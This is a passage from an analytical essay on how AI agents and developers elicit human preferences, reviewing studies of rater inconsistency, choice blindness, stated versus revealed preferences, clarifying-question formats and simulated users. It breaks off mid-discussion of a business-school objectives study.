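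Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases where the same person had scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

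These numbers can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. They also relied heavily on content to classify the cases. If they could think of no reason to prefer one score for a greeting over another, they called the inconsistency a non-attitude. But the rater might have had a reason, such as having just read a livelier greeting from another chatbot.

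In the other dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), Americans rated the harmfulness of prompts to an AI system from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of similar prompts. On three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

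Large gaps were much more common for technical prompts, occurring in 24% of cases for the reactor prompts and 22% for a pair about reverse-engineering software, but only 5% for two innocuous questions about executives at Goldman Sachs. The reworded reactor prompt referred to maximising power output, which might sound harmless to someone who knows little about reactors. That person could have a firm view on sabotage and still not recognise it in one of the prompts.

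Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful in 18.6% of cases. They measured inconsistency by how widely a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. So if inconsistent answers are noise, the noise biases the results towards leniency, and averaging will not remove it.

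The measure compares ratings of different prompts on the same theme, so a rater who distinguishes carefully between mild and serious cases can score as inconsistent. The 18.6% also seems too high. In simulated panels of five raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the researchers used only the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to add these together. If so, removing the less consistent half changes the verdict for only the 17 prompts, or about 11%. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing those raters would produce a better reward model.

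A cleaner test is to repeat the same choice. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiments in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), asking people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order each time. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers differed from a person's usual choice 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison.

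Someone flipping a coin would go against their own more frequent answer between 34% and 38% of the time, because six to ten flips usually favour one side. On the least stable comparisons, people did so more than half as often as that on average. Everyone could have chosen one patient about four times out of five, or about half could have guessed while the rest always gave the same answer, as in Converse's model.

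People were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. This supports a reply to the argument, that judgements are fairly stable when one option is clearly better. Ghafouri and colleagues agree, and expect many comparisons between a good response and a bad one to reflect real preferences. This is more reassuring about training a model to avoid obvious mistakes than about an agent's questions to users, which are most needed when no option is clearly better.

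Some changes of answer may also be improvements. Keswani and colleagues found that some people came to rely on fewer features over time, while others varied without a pattern. In the data, a person who changed her mind after thinking about a dilemma looks much like a tired person, but a developer should treat the two differently.

### Choices that people do not recognise

People can even accept a choice they never made, an effect known as choice blindness. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu reports an experiment in which fifty people recruited online each picked the better of two AI responses to each of 20 prompts. After four of these choices, they were shown the response they had rejected as if they had selected it, and asked to explain why it was better. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a response that explained why Lucifer is called the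 morning star, but then praised the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, for being specific and accurate.

People who failed to notice a swap may still have had a preference. The page showed only one response and did not label it A or B, so they may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Their explanations suggest that part of the original judgement often survived. Of the 182 explanations that didn't mention the swap, 69 (38%) matched the response the person had chosen, although it was no longer on the screen. Another 42 matched the response shown in its place, and 71 were too vague to match either. Language models did most of this sorting.

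Many of the choices were probably near-ties as well. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when random clicking would give 50%. In earlier studies that Wu cites, people noticed about 13% of swaps between photographs of faces, but a third to a half of reversals of their moral and political opinions. The methods differed, but the gap fits the idea that people with stronger views are harder to fool. So the owner of the contracts would probably object if her agent told her she had chosen to delete them all.

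The 91% is not an error rate for training data either, since developers don't normally swap raters' choices. A greater worry with agents is that a false record of a user's preference can become true. If an agent wrongly tells a user that she prefers archiving, she may start to prefer it. Wu cites experiments in which people went on to favour faces they had been tricked into thinking they chose, and in which reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote.

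### When answers change but values do not

A different answer to a reworded question can also mean that the question was ambiguous. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught people to play a simple driving game. The vehicle lost a point for every move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. People then compared short stretches of driving. They could judge each stretch by the points collected or by how good the driver's decisions were. These standards can favor different stretches, because a route that picks up an extra coin may leave the vehicle further from its destination.

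Training people to use one of these standards, or showing them the relevant score for each route, made their answers in the same game fit that standard much better. The training groups had ten people each, and the groups shown scores had about 40. Changing only the question had less effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers towards counting points, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference. These groups had only nine people each.

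Everyone in the experiments had learned the same points system, so the training and the wording changed how people turned it into an answer, not what they were told to value. This weakens the inference that people have no preference if their answers change with the question. However, the participants were applying values they had just been taught rather than their own, so the experiments don't show how much of the instability in ordinary feedback comes from ambiguity.

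### What an unstable answer is worth

A person's answer can be informative even if it varies. Suppose a user would choose Archive over Delete 75% of the times an agent might ask. Under the softmax choice rule with $\beta = 1$, Archive is then worth $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, more to her than Delete. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a tendency can be reasonable if the tendency comes from weighing real considerations differently on different days.

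They object to treating every 75% this way. If a user always clicks the top button, and the agent happens to put Archive there three times out of four, the record again shows 75% for Archive but contains no information about what she wants done with her files. A developer could expose the habit by shuffling the buttons and checking whether her answers follow the labels or the positions. An agent in the middle of a task usually gets only one click, which can't reveal the habit.

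Adding more parameters to the model of human error doesn't necessarily help. A model can account for some raters being noisier than others, but it still assumes that each rater's answers vary around some underlying value. A person with a non-attitude has no such value, so the estimate will reflect only whatever else affected her clicks.

### Whether free answers escape the problem

An open-ended question removes the influence of the listed options, but people can still make up an answer on the spot. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews about who should receive a kidney. Several participants changed their minds about whether a factor mattered while talking about it. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two of them changed their minds about whether it mattered that a patient has dependents.

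The reasons people give can be inventions too. Wu recounts an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned its position, and people explained their choice by citing differences that did not exist. Some of Wu's participants did much the same when they explained choices they had not made. An agent that asks people why they chose something therefore can't assume that the reason they give led to the choice.

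The wording of an open question can also steer people. "What should happen to the old contracts?" implies that something should happen to them, and a user with no view may invent a plan to answer it.

Free answers still have an advantage when there may be no preference. Someone with no view can write "I don't mind" even if the developer never thought to offer that answer, and a vague reply at least hints that the person has no strong preference. A click on Archive looks the same whether the person has wanted an archive for years or has never thought about it. If someone makes up their mind while typing, they draw on considerations that occurred to them rather than a list someone else wrote. Those considerations may change as they write, so an agent should give more weight to the end of the answer than to the beginning.

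## Choosing compared with saying

The main argument against open-ended questions is that people may describe even a settled preference badly. They recognise what they want when they see it, but are vague or leave things out when they write it down. Researchers can check this by collecting both choices and written answers, then seeing which better predicts what the same people do next.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran such a test with AI agents. They give the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent might book one with an extremely long layover, which she would have wanted to avoid but didn't mention, and the ticket may be non-refundable. With a record of her past flight choices, the agent might have known to avoid the layover.

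### Thirteen choices against one prompt

The experiment used lotteries instead of flights. Each of 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, with the average payment, the largest prize and a few other statistics on the screen. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices while they wrote, and had to stay on the page for at least a minute. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to score the agents. An agent's decision could determine their bonus, so they had a financial reason to write good instructions.

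Ellis and Huang set up two agents for each person, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One saw the person's 13 earlier choices and the other read the instructions. For comparison, they tested agents with less or different information.

| What the agent had to go on | Share of new choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
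| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The agent with the choices beat the agent with the instructions on every kind of question. On easy questions, where one lottery was clearly better, it scored 99% against 95%. On hard ones, where the average payments were closer or the lotteries more complicated, it scored 69% against 66%. Two choices on hard questions were enough to match the instructions, but two on easy questions were not, presumably because nearly everybody answers those the same way. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, scored 75%, so the agent used those choices well.

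### Why the instructions did worse

Claude's descriptions suggest that words can carry the information in 13 choices, and that these people didn't put it into words. Claude worked from the same choices and instructions as they did, and an agent that read Claude's descriptions did about as well as one that saw the choices. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, and people's averaged 239. Claude used the words "expected" and "value" seven times more often than people did, while people used "highest" and "chance" five times more often than Claude did.

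Some of this may reflect effort rather than ability. Few people would write 1,500 characters about lotteries in a 27-minute session that paid about $12. The gap between the two agents was also smaller for people who described themselves as more patient or more comfortable with AI tools. But AI models also differed in how useful their descriptions were. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 71% of the predictions based on its descriptions were correct, no better than with people's own instructions. The same model reached 74% when given Claude's descriptions instead.

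Some preferences also need more description than others. Suppose someone chooses between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $40, and then between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so expected utility theory, the standard economic account of risky choice, predicts she will choose the same prize both times. Many people take the certain $30 and then the 20% chance of $40. The experiment gave each person four opportunities to depart from the theory in ways like this. Among those who never did, the two agents did about equally well. The advantage of choices grew by about 1.5 percentage points with each departure, to roughly seven points for people who departed all four times.

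Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences have more dimensions, which they can weigh together when choosing without having to name them. "Take the higher average payment" is a complete instruction, but it is much harder to write down how much extra money one would give up for certainty and at what odds one would stop caring. But these people were the hardest to predict from either source, so using choices reduced the problem without removing it.

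### Who does better with which

The agent with a person's choices did better for 46% of people, the agent with their instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Luck probably accounts for much of this difference between people, because the agents disagreed on a quarter of the questions, or about three per person. When they disagree on exactly three, one of them has to score higher, even if neither source is better for that person.

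Participants also chose which of the two agents should act for them in one of the rounds that could determine their bonus. Leaving out ties, 56% chose the agent that turned out to do better, which is not statistically distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. Luck affects this result, since nobody can foresee which agent will win by one question out of 13, so participants' expectations are more informative. People who chose the agent given their instructions expected it to do better on average, but the other agent did better for them as a group. People who chose the agent given their choices correctly expected it to do better, but greatly overestimated the difference. Developers therefore can't rely on asking users which way of communicating suits them.

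An agent that has both a person's choices and their written instructions must decide which to follow when they conflict. Exactly one of the two predictions is right whenever they disagree about a pair of lotteries, so we can calculate from the overall scores that the choices were right in about 57% of the conflicts. When Ellis and Huang gave Claude both sources, it followed the written instructions in 67% of conflicts, while GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. Favoring the instructions made Claude slightly less accurate with lotteries, but it is easy to defend when an instruction is a prohibition, such as "don't delete anything signed".

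### How much the lottery result proves

A gap of three percentage points is less than half a question out of 13. The instructions added six points over an agent that knew nothing about the person, and the choices added nine, so a short paragraph of instructions gave about two-thirds of the benefit of the choices.

The test also favored learning from choices, because an agent that had seen someone choose between pairs of lotteries then had to predict how they would choose between other pairs. The easy and hard test questions were versions of earlier ones with small changes or with prizes ten times larger. Instructions might have had more of an advantage if the agent had moved on to a different task, such as choosing insurance. The result could also have changed if people had priced each lottery in the test, since Lichtenstein and Slovic's students often chose one bet but put a higher price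 on the other.

The new choices were also forced. A person who thought two lotteries equally good still had to pick one. If the agent picked the other, it scored a miss, even though the person would have been just as happy with it. That miss counts the same in the match rate as one that would have disappointed them. The match rate therefore measures how well an agent imitates a person's choices, which only roughly reflects how well it serves them.

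The most important limit in applying these results to an agent's questions is that the experiment's lists of options were complete. Each question offered two lotteries, and participants could only take one of them, so the experiment shows how useful choices are when no option can be missing. An agent asking about forty contracts can't be sure its list is complete, because the principal may want something the agent hasn't thought of.

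Lotteries also differ in only two ways, the sizes of the prizes and the chances of winning them. Ellis and Huang expect that people may find it even harder to state their preferences in more complicated decisions. That seems right, but a few choices also cover less of what matters in a complicated decision. For example, an agent could not learn about an audit in the spring from any number of past clicks on Archive and Delete.

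### Priorities, requests and ratings

Ratings of AI responses are more complicated, and choices do not have the same advantage there. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues had checked for inconsistent answers. Before talking to any chatbot, 1,396 people used sliders to rate the importance of qualities such as creativity, safety and factual accuracy. They then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models and wrote feedback in their own words after each conversation.

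Somebody other than the participants wrote the list of sliders, which left out response length, the feature most strongly associated with the ratings. Among responses to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with a score about 5.6 points higher out of 100. Participants' relative priorities among the seven qualities that Chen and colleagues analysed did not detectably predict how strongly their ratings favoured longer responses.

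People whose written feedback in other conversations asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who had asked for longer answers gave it more. This held when the researchers used only feedback from earlier conversations, so the requests could help predict later ratings. The link may be stronger than it looks, because the rules used to find these requests in the feedback caught only about a fifth of them. But requests written in the same conversation as the ratings had no detectable link with those ratings, which is odd if both express the same preference.

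People who gave a quality high priority on the sliders tended to favour models that other participants thought strong in it, but they did not favour responses that scored higher on a simple measure of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. Chen and colleagues infer that whether stated priorities match choices depends on how researchers measure the quality. A principal who tells her agent that she values "helpfulness" may accurately describe how she experiences good responses without telling the agent whether to write two paragraphs or ten.

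The reasons people gave for individual choices had the same limitation. People who said they chose a response because it was informative had usually also rated it as informative, but this reason was only weakly related to the response's length or any other feature the researchers measured. Developers have to examine the responses as well as the reasons to find out what people reward.

None of this information helped much in predicting which responses a particular person would prefer. A model that ignored who the person was put 65.8% of pairs in the right order. Adding the person's written feedback raised this by 0.13 percentage points. Adding the sliders brought no detectable improvement, and neither did using the person's ratings in other conversations to estimate how much weight they gave each feature. A better general model with no personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

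The finding that two choices can replace a written prompt doesn't carry over to this setting. Chatbots' replies vary in far more ways than lotteries do, and the typical participant had only six conversations. Chen and colleagues report that people differed in lasting ways, especially in how much they rewarded length, but simulations showed that so few conversations would give unreliable estimates for each individual. When a user asks for shorter answers, the system doesn't have to infer from ratings that length mattered more than the other differences between replies.

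### Yes-or-no prices and open amounts

Economists have compared choosing with saying for decades, because governments want to know what people would pay for things that have no market price. In a contingent valuation survey, researchers can ask a yes-or-no question about a specific price, such as "Would you pay $20 to protect this forest?" They show different people different prices and estimate the average value from how quickly agreement falls as the price rises. They can also ask an open-ended question about the most a person would pay.

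Yes-or-no questions often produce higher values than open questions. To find out which kind gets closer to the truth, Brown, Champ and colleagues (1996), in *Which response format reveals the truth about donations to a public good?*, asked people to donate toward removing roads on the north rim of the Grand Canyon. They tested each kind of question with both real and hypothetical payments. Hypothetical donations averaged about $19 with the open question and $47 with the yes-or-no question. Real donations averaged about $5 and $7, respectively.

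The form of the question therefore made a difference of $28 when the payment was imaginary, but less than $3 when people had to pay. People exaggerated what they would pay with both forms, by a factor of about four with the open question and six with the yes-or-no one. Brown and colleagues conclude that the higher yes-or-no values depend on the question being hypothetical. Agreeing to an imaginary payment is an easy way to express support for the canyon, whereas naming an amount requires some thought.

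Real donations may be too low a standard, however, because a person who cares about the canyon can give nothing and let others pay, which economists call free-riding. Poe, Clark and Schulze (1997), in *Can Hypothetical Questions Predict Actual Participation in Public Programs?*, tried to avoid this by studying a green energy programme in New York State that customers could join for $6 a month. Customers had less reason to hold back because the electricity company would go ahead only if enough people joined, and would otherwise refund everyone's money. In a laboratory version with 100 students, 47 joined, close to the 50 who would have joined if everyone had acted on what the programme was worth to them.

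The researchers then telephoned customers in the Buffalo area. They gave some a real chance to join and asked others a hypothetical question.

| What the customer heard | Share who joined, or said they would pay at least $6 |
|---|---|
| A real offer to join for $6 a month | 20.4% |
| "What is the highest amount your household would pay?" | 23.9% |
| "Would you sign up if it cost $6 a month?" | 30.5% |

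The open question came closer to actual participation, even though the real offer was a yes-or-no decision at a fixed price. Sharing a format with the test may have helped choices in the lottery experiment, but it did not help the yes-or-no question here. The sample was fairly small, with 29 people accepting the real offer. The evidence that the yes-or-no question overstated participation also became weaker once Poe and colleagues accounted for differences between the groups. Nobody who joined paid, because the company ran into financial trouble and cancelled the programme.

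Other studies are less favourable to open questions. In *Evaluating the Validity of the Dichotomous Choice Question Format in Contingent Valuation*, Loomis, Brown and colleagues (1997) describe an experiment with an art print in which hypothetical yes-or-no answers implied about twice the value of real ones. But they also report a comparison in which open and yes-or-no questions did not differ significantly. Murphy, Allen and colleagues combined 28 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* and found that people exaggerated less in the studies that asked them to choose. For the same hypothetical amount, real payments were between 42% and 66% higher in the choice studies, depending on the statistical model.

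Murphy and colleagues suggest that choosing makes people think about alternatives, and that some choice formats let them express uncertainty. But their "choice" category is broad, covering lists of amounts and choices among several options as well as yes-or-no questions. They also left out 13 studies that reported only what share of people said yes, and they warn that their results are sensitive to the statistical model. The two experiments on the Grand Canyon and green energy are better evidence about the form of the question, because each used different forms to ask about the same good. But they cover only two causes, both of which many people like to support.

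A "no" appears to be more reliable than a "yes". In *External Validity of Contingent Valuation*, Ryan, Mentzakis and colleagues (2016) asked people in Thailand whether they would buy a dental plan for preschool children at one of four prices, and later gave the same people a chance to buy it. Everyone who had said no also declined the real plan, but so did some of those who had said yes. An agent that asks "Would you like me to tidy your files at some point?" should therefore trust a refusal more than an agreement, and ask again before deleting a particular file.

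Open questions probably did fairly well in these studies because the answer was a single number. A customer can say "$4" without explaining how she weighs trees against her electricity bill. The main difficulty was that people were generous with hypothetical money, and inviting them to say yes made this worse. The lottery instructions required a rule that would settle choices the person hadn't yet seen, which is harder to give than a number.

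### When the difficulty of saying outweighs the risk of omission

The articulation problem arises when a person can recognise what she wants but can't, or doesn't, describe it well enough for someone else to act on it. She still has a preference, because her choices follow a pattern that others can learn. The omission problem arises when she could say what she wants, but the list of options doesn't contain it.

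The lottery results allow a rough comparison. Suppose an agent that offers a list gets a person's wishes right 74% of the time when the list contains her answer and never when it doesn't, while an agent that asks for a free answer gets them right 71% of the time in both cases. The list then does better only if it omits her answer less than about 4% of the time, because 96% of 74% is 71%. Pew's list of election issues and the card about jobs each omitted far more than that, between 40% and 60% of the answers people gave unprompted.

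The break-even point depends on the assumptions. If the nearest listed option is half as good as the right one, the list can omit up to 8% of answers. If difficulty in writing made written answers 15 percentage points worse instead of three, the list could omit about 20%. The lottery figures may not apply to other tasks, but they show that the omission rate has to be small when people's written answers are only slightly worse than their choices.

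The difficulty of putting preferences into words should matter more when the agent already knows all the options and the person has to trade one thing off against another. With flights, for example, the options are on record, and few people could say how much they would pay to avoid an hour of layover, but most could pick from three itineraries. If the agent books flights regularly, it can also learn from each choice, and the traveller will have later chances to correct a mistake about layovers.

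Omission should weigh more when the answer depends on a fact or plan that only the principal knows, when the possible actions are hard to list in advance, or when a wrong guess is hard to undo. The case of the forty contracts meets all three conditions. Their owner can easily write "Keep the signed ones until the audit" without explaining her attitude to risk or working out how much tidiness she would trade for safety. An agent that didn't know about the audit would be unlikely to list that option.

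Many tasks call for both kinds of question. Someone planning a family holiday can easily write that her father uses a wheelchair, but may not know how much she would pay for a sea view until she compares two hotels. An agent could first ask an open question about what any hotel must have, then show her a few that qualify and learn from her choice.

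## Clarifying questions with options written by the AI

A pollster writes one list of options for thousands of people and can test it first, while an AI agent writes its list seconds before one user reads it, and usually nobody else sees it. But the agent has information a pollster doesn't, such as which files are in the folder and what the user asked for last week, so its options can fit her situation much more closely.

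Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* explains that when Claude asks a question, the developer's application shows the user Claude's options and sends back the label of the one she picks. Unless she types something, her answer reaches the agent in the agent's own words. Other software makes it easier to type an answer. LangChain's *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*, which tells an agent how to use a question tool, allows both free-text questions and lists, and every list comes with an "Other" option. The AI agent OpenClaw also adds that option automatically and forbids the model from writing its own. This seems sensible, because a model would be most likely to omit "Other" when it wrongly treated its list as complete.

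### How the agent's guesses become the menu

An agent asks a question because it doesn't know something, and it writes the answer options using the same incomplete knowledge. So the options are most likely to leave out the right answer when the agent most needs to ask.

The agent also can't easily calculate how much this costs. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the improvement an assistant can expect from hearing the answer:

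$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\left[\max_{y} \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h,a,o]\right] - \max_{y} \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is the question, $o$ is the person's answer, $y$ is what the assistant then does, and $U(y)$ is how much that is worth to the person. The first term is the best result the assistant can expect if it asks, and the second is the best it can expect if it acts without asking.

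Suppose an agent estimates that half of people want their old contracts deleted and half want them archived, and that doing what a person wants is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth 0.5 and acting after a question is worth 1, so the agent calculates that asking adds 0.5, whether it offers the two options or leaves the answer open. A list is quicker to answer, so the agent offers the list. But suppose 40% of people want the signed contracts and the drafts treated differently, and the rest are split evenly between deleting and archiving everything. Then acting immediately satisfies 30% of people and the two-option list satisfies 60%, a gain of 0.3. An open question that everybody answered clearly would gain 0.7. The agent's calculation misses this difference because it averages only over answers the agent has thought of.

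An agent that writes the list of options also decides which answers take one click and which have to be typed. If it offers "Delete", "Archive" and "Compress into one file", someone who wants the folder left alone has to type that. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a model trained to complete tasks might tend to write options that give it something to do. A developer would have trouble noticing the pattern because every list is different. They would have to store thousands of lists and check, for example, how often they include "Leave everything as it is".

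### One hundred incomplete business problems

*Ask Before You Optimize* introduces a benchmark, OR-Clarify, that gives some idea of how often AI-written lists leave out the right answer. It has 100 planning problems of the kind companies solve with mathematical optimisation, such as routing couriers. The researchers began with complete descriptions and withheld 178 facts that could change the mathematics, between one and five per problem. A description might give the demand as 1,000 units but not whether the company can deliver some of them late. The agent has to ask about such facts before it declares itself ready to build a model. A language model plays the user, who knows the withheld facts but answers only what the agent asks.

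The researchers classed 158 of the facts as core, and 94 of the problems had at least one. The table shows how often an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro recovered all the core facts in a problem, averaged over five attempts per problem.

| How the agent asked | Recovered every core fact | Questions per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Three options, and the user must take the closest | 44.7% | 2.4 |
| Three options plus free text | 50.6% | 2.4 |
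| Open questions | 47.2% | 3.2 |

Adding the free-text option to the list raised the score by six percentage points, or between five and six problems out of 94. How open questions compared with lists with free text depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.8, the two formats tied at 58.3%, the highest score for either. With GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, open questions did better by around five points. These results give a developer little reason to prefer one format over the other.

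The researchers also audited 1,129 of the simulated user's choices from lists with a free-text option. In 132 of them (about 12%), none of the three listed options fitted the facts. The lists in the election and job surveys did much worse. But many of the business facts have only a few plausible values (a courier either returns to the depot or doesn't), so writing options for them should be easier than for a question about somebody's files.

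The benchmark probably understates the harm of a forced choice, because the agent gets credit for asking about a fact even if the answer is wrong. Suppose it asks whether couriers finish at the depot, at their last customer or at home, when they actually finish at a second depot. A user who has to take the closest option picks "at the depot". The agent now has a false answer but scores the same as if it had a true one. If the forced lists left out the true answer as often as the other lists did, an agent asking 2.4 questions per problem would collect a false answer in about one problem in four, and none of these would show up in the 44.7%.

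This scoring also makes the six-point gain hard to interpret. More accurate answers don't raise the score, so the free-text line can raise it only by changing what the agent asks next, perhaps because a typed correction brings up something new. Some of the gain may also be chance.

The content of the agent's questions mattered more than their format. The researchers' method, InterOPT, tracks unresolved gaps and ties each question to one of them. With lists and free text, it recovered all the core facts in 67.5% of problems, using ten questions per attempt. With open questions, it did so in 53.8%, using about five. Neither format helps if the agent stops before asking a necessary question, as it did in 41% of the open attempts.

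Agents can learn to ask better questions. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small language model on image requests with some details removed, rewarding it for recovering them from a simulated user. The training process had access to the missing details while the model didn't, so the model could get better at asking about details it would otherwise have overlooked. In 456 sessions with 76 people who were trying to reproduce a reference image, the trained assistant got closer to the image than the untrained one, with fewer questions and in less time. All the questions were in ordinary language, so the experiment doesn't show whether lists of options would have done better.

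### Simulated users and real ones

The simulated user in OR-Clarify typed a correction in all 132 cases where no option fitted. Real people are much less likely to do this. Pew's voters settled for a listed answer at least four times in five, and at that rate more than 100 of the 132 corrections would have been misleading clicks. The number would probably be lower for a manager whose delivery routes depend on the answer, who has more reason to type than a voter on the telephone, but it is unlikely to be zero.

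*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were excessively cooperative, were rarely frustrated or ambiguous, and gave more positive feedback. Agents also succeeded more often with them than with people. But *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult shopping tasks and too bad on hard ones. Neither study tested lists of options.

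*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) lists another common fault of simulated users, giving away information too early. OR-Clarify avoids this by forbidding its user to volunteer anything, but the rule may put open questions at a disadvantage. A person asked what should happen to her contracts might mention the audit without being asked about dates. Bringing out such details is one of the main attractions of an open question, and an agent in OR-Clarify would get no credit for it.

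### What people made of AI-written options

*If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-written options with people. Fifty volunteers imagined that they were about to hire a graphic designer and answered up to 17 questions about the project. Some filled in an ordinary form and others talked to a chatbot. In each case, one group typed its answers while the other mostly chose from options but could type instead. The chatbot wrote its options to suit what the person had already said.

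People had mixed opinions of the chatbot's options. One person found it "really nice" that the system generated answers, and another said the questions prompted useful reflection. A third found the options "a bit too closed and mechanical" when they didn't quite fit, and liked the button for typing an answer but wanted the text box open from the start. Across both the form and the chatbot, people who had options rated the system about half a point less dependable on a seven-point scale than people who typed their answers. The groups were small, with only 12 people rating the version with AI-written options, and none of them really needed a designer.

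People's answers to the chatbot scored 0.36 points higher for clarity, on a scale from 0 to 2, when they had options. But the top score required complete sentences without significant grammatical errors, and a person who clicks an AI-written option submits the AI's sentence, so some of the improvement may come from the model's own prose. The designers who later tried the system worried that clients would accept its suggestions uncritically, and good grammar could hide this. Paludan and colleagues point out that designers also have an interest in protecting their own role. The study didn't compare what people asked for with and without options, so it can't show whether the options steered them.

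*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) is more favourable to closed questions. In the study, a language model tried to match people's judgements after either interviewing them about their preferences or reading a prompt they had written unaided. AI-written yes-or-no questions worked better than people's own prompts in every setting, although there were too few participants to be sure about moral questions. People also found answering yes-or-no questions less demanding than writing a prompt. Some of the benefit presumably comes from being asked anything at all, since a question about a topic reminds people to mention it. AI-written open questions also have this advantage, and they did especially well when the task was to recommend things to read.

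### Less checking after a question

Clarifying questions can also affect what people do after they have answered. *Is That Clear?* reports an experiment in which 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions, each with two options, and gave the other half a recommendation straight away. Each person made three decisions, and in two of them the researchers had planted a mistake that broke one of the stated requirements.

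| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a recommendation with a mistake unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also asked for fewer changes to make the recommendation suit their tastes, which was the purpose of the questions. But they felt less need to double-check, and they accepted more mistakes.

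People were more likely to accept a mistake when it concerned something the assistant had asked about. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend a lock for self-installation that would arrive after two weeks, when the instructions required installation within one. People accepted 60% of the recommendations with this kind of mistake and pointed out the mistake 23% of the time. When the mistake concerned something the assistant hadn't asked about, they accepted 43% of the recommendations and pointed out the mistake 37% of the time.

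The effect has two plausible explanations. Answering a question may make a topic feel settled, or people may relax when they see that a recommendation reflects their choice. The experiment can't distinguish between these, because the assistant always followed people's answers. It also had no group that answered in free text, so the effect may come from questions in general rather than from lists of options. Nobody had to live with the lock they chose, so people with more at stake might check more carefully. Still, an agent that asks its principal which archive format she prefers shouldn't assume she has read the rest of its plan just because she says nothing about it.

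### When a text box comes with suggestions

Even when a question is open-ended, an AI can influence people's answers if it helps write them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. The assistant changed the opinions people expressed in their posts, according to independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

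The survey result matters most here because people's later answers changed as well as their posts. The suggestions therefore seem to have influenced what people thought, or at least what they were willing to say a few minutes later. A change in the posts alone could have meant that people were accepting convenient sentences they didn't believe. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how this influence might happen. Suggestions appear while people are still working out what to say, so they affect which ideas feel natural to pursue next. People then rewrite the AI's idea in their own voice with their own examples. The study was not designed to establish cause and effect, and its strongest conclusions apply to assistants that push an opinion.

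An agent's suggestions are usually less one-sided than that. But if a principal types "The old contracts" and the software offers to finish the sentence with "can be deleted", she is in effect looking at a list with one option. Her answer will look like free text in the agent's records, so the agent may trust it too much. A developer who wants an unprompted answer should turn off suggestions in the text box.

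### An open question first, then a list

An agent can ask an open question first, then show a list to remind the person of what she left out, which is often a great deal. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to write down everything that mattered in choosing a business school, a decision they had already made. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a list of 28 and marked which of those they had written down.

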